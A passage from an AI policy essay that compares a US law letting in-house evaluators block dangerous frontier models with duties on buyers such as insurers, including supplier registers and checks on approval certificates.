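A law like this would address several of the problems that a buyer can't solve. Evaluators inside the company could examine models that no customer can buy. Elected governments have a better claim than an insurer to decide what risk the public should bear, and they can act before anyone is hurt. Since the rules would bind every American frontier developer, a company that slowed down would not lose ground to a domestic rival that refused to.

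Lifland supports the law's power to block dangerous models, but expects decisions about blocking them to be disputed because the science of assessing these risks is so undeveloped. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland wants an early pause and an agreement with China, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and America's lead is much shorter than that. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and would rely partly on export controls to stop China from catching up.

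Amodei also has a stake in the outcome, since his company would be subject to these rules and might cope with them better than smaller rivals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation that passes.

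### What buyers' duties would add

If a regulator had evaluators inside every developer, it would learn almost nothing new from an insurer's questionnaire. Answering hundreds of separate questionnaires would also take up safety staff's time. Buyers would be more useful in tasks the regulator can't easily do itself.

One such task is showing who depends on which model. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that supervisors chose the critical suppliers under DORA by starting with the registers that financial firms keep. A similar register for AI would take the insurer little extra work, because it already has to record its technology contracts. The authorities could then see which hospitals, banks and power companies would be in trouble if a dangerous model had to be withdrawn overnight.

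A regulator can also enforce a rule through buyers when it cannot reach the developer directly. A European authority, for example, can tell European companies to stop using that developer's models. This would work best against a developer that needs European customers. It would do much less about an open-weight model that earns its developer nothing in Europe, or a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

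A law could make the buyer's part very simple. The insurer would check that an authorised body had examined the developer and that the approval was still valid, much as a haulage firm checks that a lorry is approved for the road. It would not have to judge the developer's safety itself. A broker with ten employees could make this check in a few minutes. The buyer would remain responsible for its own use of the model and would have to stop using it if the approval lapsed.

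This arrangement needs an authority willing to refuse approval. If the authority approved every developer that filled in the forms, its certificate would be as uninformative as the papers that accompany smuggled coltan. Buyers should therefore keep the right to ask further questions and to choose a safer supplier than the law requires.
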